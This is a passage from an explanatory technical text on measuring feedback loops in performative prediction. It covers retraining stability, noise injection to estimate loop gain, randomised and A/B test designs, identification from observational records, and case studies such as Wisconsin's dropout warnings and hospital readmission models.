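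One such algorithm retrains on all past data instead of only the latest batch. In the cut-off example, a developer who starts with a forecast of 1 and retrains this way deploys 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, which get closer to 0.5. But the outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1. With a stable mixture, the developer has no reason to keep searching for a better fixed model, but the environment may keep changing, and similar people may receive different predictions by chance.

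This approach can also require many deployments, and the number of deployments is often the main constraint. Farina and Perdomo describe a large platform that collects hundreds of thousands of records a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their September 2026 method uses each deployment to rule out part of the remaining parameter space. It needs roughly *d* · log(1/*e*) deployments for a model with *d* parameters and a tolerated error of *e*. They proved that in the worst case no method can do much better at high accuracy.

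Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the formula gives about 70 deployments for 10 parameters and an error of 0.001, but billions for a billion parameters, so the method suits only small models. It still requires a convex loss. If εβ/γ is at most one, the developer can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. This works even when the ratio is exactly one, provided the parameters stay within fixed bounds.

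### Adding external drift

The theory so far attributes every change in the data to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add external drift by treating the data in round *t* as a mixture:

*D*ₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)*D*(θ) + αₜ*P*ₜ.

*P*ₜ is a distribution that the model doesn't affect, and αₜ is its share of the data. One retraining now multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 1.5 and 40% of the data come from outside the loop, this bound is 0.9, and retraining can converge where the original condition gave no guarantee.

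The stable model now moves as the external data change, and a strong loop amplifies that movement. In the mean-estimation example with ε at 1.5 and an external share of 40%, the loop gain is 0.9 and the multiplier is 10. A lasting rise of 1 in the external mean raises the overall mean by 0.4 at first, but raises the stable estimate by 0.4 × 10 = 4. An engineer who saw the estimate rise by 4 could easily attribute the whole rise to either the model or the outside world, although both were necessary to produce it.

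Whether external data help depends on how steady they are. Lee and Zrnic simulated strategic borrowers using records of 30,000 credit card customers and compared the retrained models with the moving stable model. Retraining did better with a quickly shrinking share of external data when those data jumped at random each round. When the external data stayed fixed, retraining did better if their share shrank slowly, and best if they made up the whole data set.

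## Measuring gain by randomising live predictions

Engineers can measure loop gain by making small random changes to a model's predictions and checking how much of each change comes back in the next prediction. Wager and colleagues designed this method for large systems in which many classifiers use one another's outputs. Nobody has a list of every route by which a prediction can return to the model in such a system, so engineers can't switch the routes off one at a time and measure the difference. Random changes work without a list because they are part of the published prediction and follow every route it takes.

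### Adding noise and reading off the gain

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. The model computes a raw prediction for each item, such as a page's newsiness score.
2. The engineers draw a small random number for each item, add it to the raw prediction and publish only the sum.
3. One cycle later, the model computes new raw predictions for the same items.
4. The engineers fit a straight line to the new predictions against the random numbers. The slope of the line is the gain.

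Suppose the gain is 0.3 and a page with a raw score of 60 is published with a score of 62. Its next score will be 0.6 points higher than it would otherwise have been. This effect is too small to detect on a single page, whose score may move by several points for other reasons. But those movements are unrelated to the random numbers, so over thousands of pages they average out and the effect of the noise remains.

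Chamandy and colleagues stress that the noise must be kept secret, so that other teams receive only the noisy value. If one team kept using the raw score, the raw score's influence on the next score would be unrelated to the noise, and the slope would not include that influence.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error, is approximately

*s*/(σ√*n*),

where *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of the new predictions, σ is the spread of the noise and *n* is the number of items. With 50,000 items, a natural spread of 1 and noise of 0.1, it is 1/(0.1 × 224), or about 0.045. A 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.09 either side of the estimate. That is precise enough for most purposes at a gain of 0.3, but at 0.9 it leaves the multiplier anywhere between about 5 and 80. Halving the error takes twice as much noise or four times as many items.

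Engineers can also compare the same noise with predictions two cycles later. In an isolated loop, the share of the noise that remains should equal the square of the gain. If more remains, as in the pair of coupled models described earlier, something outside the model is carrying the noise.

### Using the current prediction to reduce the error

Much of the variation in the new predictions is predictable, since a page with a high score today will usually have a high score tomorrow. Wager and colleagues therefore subtract from each new prediction its expected value given the current raw prediction, and fit the line to what is left. They can estimate the expected value by drawing a smooth curve through the pairs of current and new predictions.

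Only the leftover variation now counts towards the standard error. If successive predictions have a correlation of 0.95, less than 10% of the variance is left, and the standard error in the example falls from 0.045 to 0.014. Without this step, the same precision would require about ten times as many items. High correlation between successive predictions, which makes an ordinary regression of tomorrow's score on today's so misleading, therefore makes this estimate more precise.

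### Fitting curved feedback

When the response is curved, a single slope gives only an average of many local gains. Let *f*(*y*) be the amount that publishing a prediction *y* adds to the next prediction. For an item with raw prediction *y* and noise ν,

new prediction − expected new prediction = *f*(*y* + ν) − average of *f*(*y* + ν) over all possible noise + unrelated variation.

Comparing two pages with the same raw score but different noise therefore shows how *f* changes around that score. Wager and colleagues build *f* from splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces, and add a jump wherever they have reason to expect one. They then use ordinary least squares to find the combination that fits best.

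The data can be used to estimate only differences in *f*, not its overall level, so Wager and colleagues arbitrarily set its average to zero. If publishing a prediction, whatever its value, raised every later score by 2 points, this method would not detect the increase. The gain would still be correct, because it depends only on the slope of *f*.

In simulations with 100,000 pairs of predictions, the method recovered six feedback functions, including one with no feedback, but it was less precise at high predicted probabilities, where there were few items. Jumps in the feedback function are even harder to estimate, because only items that the noise might push across the threshold provide information about them. The method also assumes that feedback adds the same amount whether or not a page is truly newsy.

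### The search-engine pilot

The search-engine test mentioned earlier was a pilot for this method. It used about 100,000 log records from a classifier that was about to become more closely connected to other predictive systems. Wager and colleagues trained the classifier on half of the records and used the other half to simulate feedback over five periods, adding noise with a spread of 0.1 in each period. They measured predictions in log-odds, a scale on which zero means a probability of 50%.

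They created the feedback themselves with about six rules. A typical rule raised a feature by a random amount in the next period if the feature was already high and the published prediction was above zero. Because they had written the rules, they could compute what the classifier would have predicted without feedback and check the estimated curve against the best possible answer. The estimate had roughly the right shape, even though the rules broke the assumption that feedback adds the same amount to every item with the same prediction. However, they had allowed for a jump at zero in advance, which made the task easier.

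The pilot therefore tested detection and did not measure feedback in the live classifier.

### Choosing the amount of noise

More noise gives a better estimate of the gain but makes the published predictions worse. The noise also feeds back through the loop, so if engineers add fresh noise every cycle and the gain is 0.9, the spread of the total disturbance grows to about 2.3 times that of the added noise.

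Wager and colleagues give a formula for whether adding noise to predictions to estimate the gain, then using the estimate to subtract feedback from later predictions, reduces overall error. For 50,000 items whose predictions have a mean of zero and a spread of 1, the best noise level is about 0.07. The noise and the remaining error in the estimated gain then add about 0.009 to the mean squared error. Ignoring the feedback instead adds the square of the gain, so estimating and subtracting it reduces the error only if the gain is above about 0.095.

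Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions for 100,000 items with a gain of 0.3, and tried three noise levels. With noise of 0.1, the early corrected predictions were about as bad as uncorrected ones, then improved quickly but unevenly. Noise of 0.7 worked well. Noise of 1.3 made the early predictions poor and added little stability later. The simulated predictions grew over the year, so any error in the estimated gain mattered more, which favoured more noise than in the calculation above.

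### Assigning predictions at random

A more drastic experiment assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 with equal probability, without using a model. Researchers later compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) calls this method outcome performativity A/B detection. Researchers can use it while they are still collecting labels, before anyone has trained a model.

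Randomising the predictions is essential because a good model gives high predictions to cases that were already likely to have the outcome. Without randomisation, cases with high predictions would have the outcome much more often than cases with low predictions, even if nobody saw the predictions.

This test measures only how much predictions change outcomes. To calculate the gain, engineers would also need to know how much a change in outcomes alters the next model's predictions.

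If the outcome rates in the two groups are *a* and *b*, the formula for the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²].

For rates of 10% and 12%, this is 3.84 × 0.3916/0.0008, or about 1,880. Gower-Winter and Krempl describe the result as the minimum needed for detection, but a sample of that size has only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. At that size, the average difference equals the threshold for significance, and random variation puts about half of all experiments below it. Reaching the conventional 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, requires about twice as many cases.

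| Outcome rates | Cases per group for even odds | Cases per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 98 | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 340 | 680 |
| 10% and 12% | 1,880 | 3,840 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,220 | 14,750 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of rates that cannot be distinguished with a given budget. They found a real example in data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position had a detectable effect on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The men's effect was so small that they detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000 and 9% of samples of 10,000.

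Even in a large sample, a negative result is only weak evidence that predictions don't affect outcomes, because the test compares averages. Suppose a prediction of 1 raises the outcome rate from 10% to 14% in half the population and lowers it from 14% to 10% in the other half. Both groups in the experiment would have a rate of 12%, so the test would detect no effect.

### When random predictions would be unethical

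To detect a difference between 10% and 12% with 80% power, a hospital would have to give nearly 7,700 patients a prediction unrelated to their condition. If doctors acted on those predictions, some patients who could have recovered would receive palliative care instead of treatment meant to cure them. Banks that acted on random credit predictions would refuse reliable borrowers and lend to people who could not repay. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that if effects are subtle and random predictions would be too costly or unethical, deploying a model may be wrong unless another method can detect the feedback.

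Small noise is less intrusive, but it can still be harmful near a cut-off. In the earlier ECMO example, the hospital treats patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. Noise of one percentage point could deny treatment to a patient with a predicted chance of 10.5%. An ethics committee might accept randomisation where doctors don't know which of two treatments is better. The results would then describe only those cases, and feedback could be stronger in cases where randomisation isn't allowed.

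### What item-level noise misses

Wager and colleagues treat the model's parameters as fixed, so their method leaves out feedback through retraining. Engineers would learn little about that feedback by retraining the model on the noisy period. Independent noise with a spread of 0.1 averages only about 0.0004 over 50,000 items, so it would hardly change the new model's overall level. Any change it caused in the model would also affect items that had received different noise, so a line fitted to each item's own noise would miss most of that effect.

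Effects that pass through other users or items disappear from the estimate for a similar reason. Suppose raising one page's score by 1 point raises its own next score by 0.1, and raising all other pages' scores by 1 point adds another 0.4, because readers come to expect news from the search engine and click on it more. If every score rises together, the gain is 0.5. With independent noise, the other pages' contributions cancel out and the estimate is 0.1, so engineers would expect a multiplier of about 1.1 instead of the true value of 2.

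Competition between items causes the opposite error. If featuring one page pushes another off the screen, a page's outcome may rise 0.3 points when noise adds one point to its own score, and fall 0.2 points when every other score rises by one point. Item-level noise would then give an estimated gain of 0.3, although the gain from raising every score together would be only 0.1.

### Perturbing the whole model

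To measure feedback through retraining, engineers have to change the model itself. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called policy perturbation. The developer deploys the current model and one extra version for each parameter, with that parameter shifted by a small amount η, and collects data from every version. In a preliminary paper with the same title, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest charging slightly different prices in different local markets.

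The aim is to estimate how much each parameter of the next model changes per unit change in each parameter of the current one. With a single parameter, this is the loop gain through retraining. It describes the response near the deployed model, whereas εβ/γ is an upper limit across all possible models.

The calculation relies on the score, which measures how much more or less likely each possible record becomes as a parameter increases. In the earlier mean-estimation example, the outcomes have mean *m* = μ + εθ, so raising the published estimate θ makes outcomes above the mean more likely and outcomes below it less likely. If the outcomes follow a bell curve with variance *v*, the score of an outcome *z* is ε(*z* − *m*)/*v*. Each outcome shifts the retrained estimate in proportion to *z* − *m*. The average product of the score and *z* − *m* is ε*v*/*v* = ε, which is the gain.

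The score is unknown in practice, so Gao and colleagues estimate it by score matching. They choose a flexible formula for the score and adjust it to minimise its average squared error. That error depends on the unknown score, but they show algebraically that the unknown part equals a quantity they can estimate by comparing data from the original and shifted models. Choosing η involves the same kind of compromise as choosing the noise, because a small shift is hard to distinguish from sampling error, while a large one reaches parts of the curve where the response is different.

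The number of versions required limits the method. A policy with 10 parameters needs 11 versions in every round, and a neural network with a billion parameters would need about a billion. Engineers could shift a large model in a few chosen directions, but they would learn nothing about the feedback in the others.

Gao and colleagues wanted the gain mainly to calculate correct confidence intervals. An error in one model changes the data for the next, so part of the error carries over. If each retraining adds new sampling variance Σ and the gain is *g*, the total variance settles at Σ/(1 − *g*²). At a gain of 0.57, an interval that ignores earlier errors is about 18% too narrow, so a nominal 95% interval should contain the correct value only about 89% of the time.

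Simulations by Gao and colleagues agree closely with this. In their model of a loan market, higher interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers, which changes the data for the next model. With a gain of 0.57, intervals contained the correct parameter in 88.8% of 10,000 repetitions when calculated without inherited error, and in 94.7% when calculated with it. The table shows coverage for the performatively stable model, which is higher because they widened those intervals to allow for the remaining distance to that model.

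| Experiment | Source of the score | Feedback strength | Typical error in the estimate | Coverage, inherited error ignored | Coverage, inherited error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, weak feedback | Score matching | 0.008 | 0.006 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Loans, strong feedback | Score matching | 0.57 | 0.033 | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Support for students | Known rule | 0.13 | 0.044 | 96.4% | 96.6% |
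| Language-model routing | Known rule | 0.07 | 0.011 | 98.6% | 98.6% |

In the student experiment, a model predicts who will do well at school, and students with low predictions are more likely to receive support. The student profiles are real, but a neural network simulates the results. In the routing experiment, a small program called a router sends each question to a fast or slow mode of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. After five attempts at the question, the mode that gave the best answer becomes the label for training the next router.

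Score matching was necessary only in the loan experiments. In the others, Gao and colleagues computed the score from the rule that assigned support or chose the mode. In the loan experiments, they also gave the method a formula that could represent the true score exactly, an advantage it would not have on a real system. Under these conditions, the estimate was accurate when feedback was strong, but when feedback was weak, the typical error was almost as large as the feedback itself. The method has not yet been shown to work on a live system.

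### A/B tests that share training data

Many companies already randomise whole models in A/B tests, which assign some users to a new algorithm (the treatment) and others to the existing one (the control). Comparing the two groups usually doesn't reveal the new algorithm's full effect, including feedback, because companies usually train both algorithms on the combined data from all users, so the groups interfere with each other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

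Shared data can hide a loop. Suppose a new algorithm directly raises viewing of recent videos by 2 points, and any rise in the training data causes a further rise in viewing half as large. The gain is 0.5, so launching the algorithm for everyone would eventually raise viewing by 4 points. The table shows what an A/B test would measure once the loop had settled.

| Test | Rise in control arm | Rise in treatment arm | Measured effect |
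|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data, 10% of users treated | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Shared data, 50% of users treated | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Separate data for each arm | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With shared data, feedback raises both arms equally and cancels out of the comparison. Engineers who ran both kinds of test could calculate the gain as 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of this spillover in a large commercial recommender. The company boosted recently published content in randomly chosen countries that made up 25% of its traffic. Viewing of recent content also rose in control countries, especially those whose users had previously watched much the same content as users in treated countries. The evidence is only suggestive, because it compares viewing before and after the change and the company did not randomise how much countries' viewing overlapped.

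*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports two cases from the gaming platform Roblox. A new thumbnail format showed no significant effect in A/B tests but a positive one after launch, and changes to ranking algorithms had larger benefits after launch than in tests. Feedback could explain both patterns, but so could external drift or creators redesigning their thumbnails to suit the new format.

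Shared data make a test underestimate the effect of a full launch if spillover moves the control arm towards the treatment arm. Researchers often assume that the test gives an underestimate, and *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment that treated 10% of users, presents its estimates as lower bounds for this reason. If the gain in the example were −0.6 instead of 0.5, the test would overestimate the effect, because it would still measure 2 points but a full launch would raise viewing by only 1.25.

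Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove this for algorithms that learn which of several options is best by trying them. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far, so on its own it may settle permanently on a poor one. In a shared test, it can outperform the other algorithm by learning from that algorithm's experiments while avoiding the losses from experimenting itself. After a full launch, it would no longer have the other algorithm's data. Li, Wang and Wang propose checking the result by gradually giving the apparent winner more users. If the platform's overall performance falls, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

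### Training each arm separately

The obvious remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a case where this is necessary. Algorithm B chooses items using a feature that algorithm A cannot access. When both train on one shared log, A attributes the success of B's choices to the wrong causes and makes worse recommendations for as long as the test lasts. Separate logs solve the problem but leave each algorithm with less data.

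*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes a compromise called weighted training. An additional model estimates how likely each record was to come from the treatment arm, given its features. Each arm's algorithm then learns from all the data but gives more weight to records typical of its own arm. If the two arms produce identical data, both algorithms can make full use of every record.

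Si compared this with other methods on a simulated video platform with 1.28 million users per test. The simulation could compute the true effect of a full launch. The table shows errors in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points. False alarms come from tests in which both arms used the same algorithm. A sound method should produce them in about 5% of these tests.

| Method | Average error, 50% treated | Average error, 20% treated | Random spread, 50% treated | False alarms |
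|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining during the test | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | −1.9 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Separate training nearly removed the bias when the arms were the same size. With 20% of users treated, the bias returned because the treatment algorithm had much less data than the control. Brennan and colleagues describe avoiding this imbalance by comparing two equally small arms and leaving the remaining users out of the analysis. Both algorithms may still perform worse than they would with full data, and the drop may be larger for one than for the other.

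The false alarms arise instead because the standard formula treats every user as an independent observation, even though all users in an arm depend on the same trained model. Chance differences in how that model develops therefore shift all their results together. For separate training, the formula gave a standard error of 0.1 points when the real spread was 1.5. Engineers could measure this variation by training several independent copies of each algorithm, but Zheng and Zhao say that even two separate models can be prohibitively expensive on a large platform. Weighted training had a lower false alarm rate, about 10% for both viewing time and the share of videos that users finished, but it also requires two models.

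Other designs separate the arms by choosing which users or items belong to each. A company can randomise clusters of similar users, such as countries, so that most of the data relevant to a user come from the same arm. It can also divide both users and items so that the arms share neither. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that ordinary A/B tests could overstate how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by a factor of nearly ten. In their main comparison, dividing both users and items reduced this bias most and clustering reduced it least. But clustering left each algorithm with its full supply of data and items, so it didn't introduce a bias in the opposite direction.

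A company can also switch all users back and forth between the two algorithms, so that only one runs at a time. But effects carry over from one period to the next. If retraining takes a week, for example, daily switching would attribute much of each algorithm's feedback to the other.

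## Estimating feedback from records when no experiment is possible

An outside researcher usually can't alter a company's predictions, and a hospital or bank may have good reasons not to randomise its own. They can still study records of the model's inputs, its predictions and the outcomes that followed. Without an experiment, they have to rely on assumptions to estimate feedback from these records.

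### Why ordinary records are ambiguous

Most deployed models are deterministic, so the same features always produce the same prediction. Suppose a lender predicts a default risk of *ŷ* = 0.6*x* for a borrower with debt level *x*, and the actual default rate *y* is also 0.6*x*. At least three explanations fit the records perfectly:

- Debt alone causes default, and *y* = 0.6*x*.
- Debt and the prediction both contribute, and *y* = 0.3*x* + 0.5*ŷ*.
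- The prediction alone causes default, through the interest rate, and *y* = *ŷ*.

Changing the prediction has no effect on defaults in the first case, changes them by half as much in the second, and changes them by the same amount in the third. Even unlimited records of this kind could not determine the effect, because borrowers with the same debt always receive the same prediction. Statisticians call such an effect not identifiable. The records lack overlap, which would require similar borrowers to receive different predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem affects every deterministic model whose predictions influence outcomes, unless researchers add further assumptions.

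Replacing the model can help distinguish the three explanations. If the lender switches to *ŷ* = 0.4*x*, they imply default rates of 0.6*x*, 0.5*x* and 0.4*x*. But a recession in the same month could also change the default rate, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate feedback from external drift.

### Predicting from predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the logged prediction. If this model separates the two influences correctly, engineers can give it the predictions of a proposed replacement model and estimate the outcomes before deploying the replacement. Like the test with randomly assigned predictions, this method measures only the outward link, not the loop gain.

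The researchers tested the method on US census records, to which they added a simulated effect of predictions on outcomes. With a deterministic linear predictor, the second model attributed the outcome entirely to the prediction, even with 200,000 records. Its forecasts for a new predictor were worse than those of a model that ignored the logged predictions. The method worked in the same simulation when the predictions were random, discrete or sufficiently complex.

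**Random predictions.** If predictions contain some noise, borrowers with the same debt receive different predictions, and the second model can compare these borrowers. Engineers can inject noise, as in the previous section, but some organisations already add it to protect privacy. Even a small amount of noise was enough in the simulation. The results apply only to predictions that a given borrower had some chance of receiving.

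**Discrete predictions.** Many systems turn a score into a few categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". If default risk otherwise changes smoothly with debt, a jump in defaults where the category changes reveals the category's effect. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, measures the effect only near the cut-off. To extend the result to everyone, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the prediction's effect doesn't depend on the borrower's features. This assumption would be wrong if, for example, a high interest rate harmed poor borrowers more than rich ones.

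**Complex predictors.** Suppose debt *x* has a linear effect on default, but the lender's predictor is curved, with *ŷ* = *x* + *x*². If defaults follow 0.7*x* + 0.5*x*², the curvature must come from the prediction. The prediction's effect is therefore 0.5, which leaves 0.2 for debt. But the same defaults would occur if debt had a curved effect and predictions had none. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues see no reason why the direct effect of the features should resemble the effect of predictions. But developers train predictors to match outcomes, so a good predictor tends to curve wherever the outcomes do, which makes the complexity assumption hard to defend without other evidence.

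All three versions assume that predictions don't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome. They also require records of the predictions, which public datasets rarely include.

### Treating a platform as a controller

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, use sudden changes in people's behaviour instead of random changes in predictions. They treat a platform as a controller, which repeatedly observes a system and adjusts its actions, much as a thermostat does. For a video platform, let *x*(*t*) be the hours a user spends on a category of video in week *t*, and *u*(*t*) the number of such videos the platform recommends:

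*x*(*t*) = *f*(*x*(*t* − 1)) + *g*(*u*(*t* − 1)) + shock

*u*(*t*) = *h*(*x*(*t*)) + *r*(*u*(*t* − 1)).

Here *f* describes the user's habits, *g* is the outward link and *h* is the return link, while *r* describes how similar the platform keeps its recommendations from week to week. A shock is any outside influence on viewing, such as a news event.

Suppose the platform follows the fixed rule *u*(*t*) = 0.5*x*(*t*) + 0.4*u*(*t* − 1), where *u*(*t*) is the number of videos it recommends to a user in week *t* and *x*(*t*) is the number of hours the user watches that week. Two groups of users each watch 10 hours this week. Last week the platform recommended 4 videos to each user in the first group and 9 to each user in the second, because a news event had raised the second group's viewing. This week it recommends 6.6 and 8.6 videos on average. If the second group watches 1 hour more than the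 first next week, each extra recommendation adds half an hour of viewing. Each extra hour of viewing in turn adds 0.5 recommendations, so a quarter of any change in recommendations comes back through viewing.

The comparison needs shocks in two successive weeks. The earlier shock makes past recommendations differ, and the later one allows current viewing to still be the same. Cheng and colleagues prove that two shocks are enough if the platform responds to them, and that one is generally not enough when researchers observe only one earlier period. If all the relationships are linear, one shock can be enough with a longer record. The comparison also depends on the platform's own memory, because if *r* were zero, users with the same current viewing would get the same recommendations, and the original ambiguity would return.

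The most questionable assumption is that older events influence next week's viewing only through this week's viewing and recommendations. If the news event left the second group with a lasting interest that this week's viewing hours did not reflect, the method would wrongly attribute the effect of that interest to the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues argue that researchers can add measures of long-term habits to each user's description. But each added measure makes it harder to find similar users who received different recommendations.

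They demonstrated this trade-off with US avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the platform's action and purchases as the response. Adjusting for purchases in one earlier period, they estimated that higher prices reduced purchases by about 15%. When they adjusted for nine periods, about 26% of the data had no comparable case with a high price. The test shows the advantage of assuming a short memory, but no experiment was available to check the 15% estimate.

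### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Schools received a list of students, each labeled green, yellow or red (Route Fifty, *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm*, 2023).

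Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system using records of about 215,000 eighth-graders. The warnings were meant to be self-negating, since a red label should bring a student extra help and make graduation more likely. Students' outcomes also fed back into the system, because the department trained new models every year on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes. The model for 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so one cycle took at least five years.

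About 97% of students with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk. These figures show that the system could rank students by risk, but not whether the labels had any effect. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design. The system added a margin of about 3 percentage points to each student's estimated chance of graduating and assigned a high-risk label if the result was still below 78.5%. Students just above and just below this line were almost identical apart from their labels. The analysis included only districts that regularly logged in to see the scores.

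| Change in label | Maximum distance from cut-off | Students | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 points | −4 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high risk | 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 points | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate risk | 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

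The main estimate, the increase of 4.8 points, would be a large benefit for a student, but the study could not rule out an effect of zero. A study of this precision would detect a true effect of that size only about 28% of the time, and would need about four times as many students near the cut-off to reach 80% power. Even a system covering a whole state left fewer than 2,000 students for the main comparison.

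These estimates also allow a rough calculation of the feedback. About 6% of students were in the moderate category, which was about 6 points wide, so lowering every score by 1 point would move roughly 1% of students below each cut-off. If all districts responded like those in the analysis, graduation would rise by 1% of 4.8 points plus 1% of 2.2 points, or 0.07 points. If retraining passed all of this change on to later scores, the loop gain would be about −0.07. Using the ends of both confidence intervals gives a range from −0.19 to 0.05. Feedback through the labels was therefore probably too weak to destabilise retraining, whether or not the labels helped the students who received them.

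Schools could also see the numerical scores, so the labels might not capture every effect. Perdomo and colleagues therefore tried predicting from predictions, using differences between each year's models as a source of variation. Adding the system's outputs to the student features did not change the average squared error, which stayed at 0.052. They caution that the differences between years may not have been random enough for the method to work.

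Nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the warnings. A weak effect could mean that the warnings went to the wrong students, that schools did nothing, or that the help did not work. In a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools elsewhere in the Midwest, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but other measured outcomes did not change.

Perdomo and colleagues also used the size of the effect to judge whether individual predictions were worth having. They compared them with predictions based only on information about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students ranked most at risk, 61% graduated on time when the ranking used individual predictions and 68% when it used school and district information, so both groups included many students who could benefit from help. The researchers concluded that, for any effect within their confidence interval, directing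 help to struggling schools would probably raise graduation by as much as the individual scores did.

### When a medical warning prevents the outcome

Hospitals usually record treatments, so researchers have more data to work with. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians can respond to a warning by arranging a follow-up appointment after five days. As with the blood-pressure warnings described earlier, effective treatment makes the model look less accurate.

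Looking only at untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because clinicians choose whom to treat. Suppose the model flags 100 frail patients, of whom 60% would return without follow-up, and 100 healthier patients, of whom 20% would. Without follow-up, 40% of the flagged patients would return. Clinicians arrange follow-up for 90 of the frail patients and 50 of the healthier ones. Of the 60 left untreated, 6 frail and 10 healthier patients return, or 27%. The warnings look too pessimistic because the untreated patients are healthier than the flagged group as a whole. For the same reason, the model's low-risk predictions look too accurate among untreated patients it did not flag.

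The usual correction gives more weight to untreated patients of the kinds that clinicians usually treat. One in ten frail patients went untreated, so each of those counts as 10, while each untreated sturdier patient counts as 2. The weighted number of returns is 6 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 80 out of 200, which is the correct 40%. This works only if the records show who was frail and clinicians left some frail patients untreated. If they treated all of them, there would be no overlap, and the hospital would need an experiment or further assumptions.

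Feng and colleagues compare three standards for monitoring such a model:

- Its warnings and reassurances must remain accurate enough on average, under each treatment option. Hospitals can understand this standard easily, but it may miss a decline that affects only some patients.
- They must remain accurate enough within each chosen subgroup. This can reveal more local problems, but requires more data.
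- Its predicted risks must not be too extreme for any kind of patient. This is the strictest standard and can raise an alarm sooner, but the alarm may concern a very small group or a fault that existed from the start.

A hospital can apply each standard to ordinary records or to data from patients it randomly assigns to follow-up. Feng and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which question the monitoring should answer, because the options differ in their assumptions and in how quickly they detect a fault.

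Retraining is also dangerous, because the new model may learn that patients who needed treatment were never at risk. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) calls this distortion performative bias. In its numerical example, about half of all cases end badly without a warning system. A model trained on those cases flags the riskiest ones, acting on the warnings prevents every bad outcome among them, and the overall rate of bad outcomes falls to about 1 in 33. A second model trained on the resulting records underestimates the risk and issues too few warnings, so bad outcomes become more common again.

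To avoid this, the new model should predict what would happen if there were no warning system. Boeken and colleagues prove that records collected during deployment can't reveal this risk without an experiment or additional information. One solution is to record the variables through which the system affects outcomes, such as the treatment given, both with and without the system in use. Researchers can then proceed in three steps:

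1. Use the records from deployment to learn how outcomes depend on patients' features and treatment.
2. Apply that relationship to patients from before deployment, whose treatment the system did not influence.
3. Train the new model to predict the resulting outcomes from the features alone.

The method assumes that the system affects patients only through the recorded variables. If warnings also made nurses check patients more often, and nobody recorded the checks, the estimated risk would still be too low.

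### The dispute over self-exciting markets

Financial researchers have tried to use only the timing of events to measure feedback. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) studied 24 million price changes between 1998 and 2010 in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on a US share index. It used the Hawkes process introduced earlier, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. If each event directly triggers *n* others on average, it eventually leads to *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = *n*/(1 − *n*) others, so the triggered share of all events is *n*, which is called the branching ratio.

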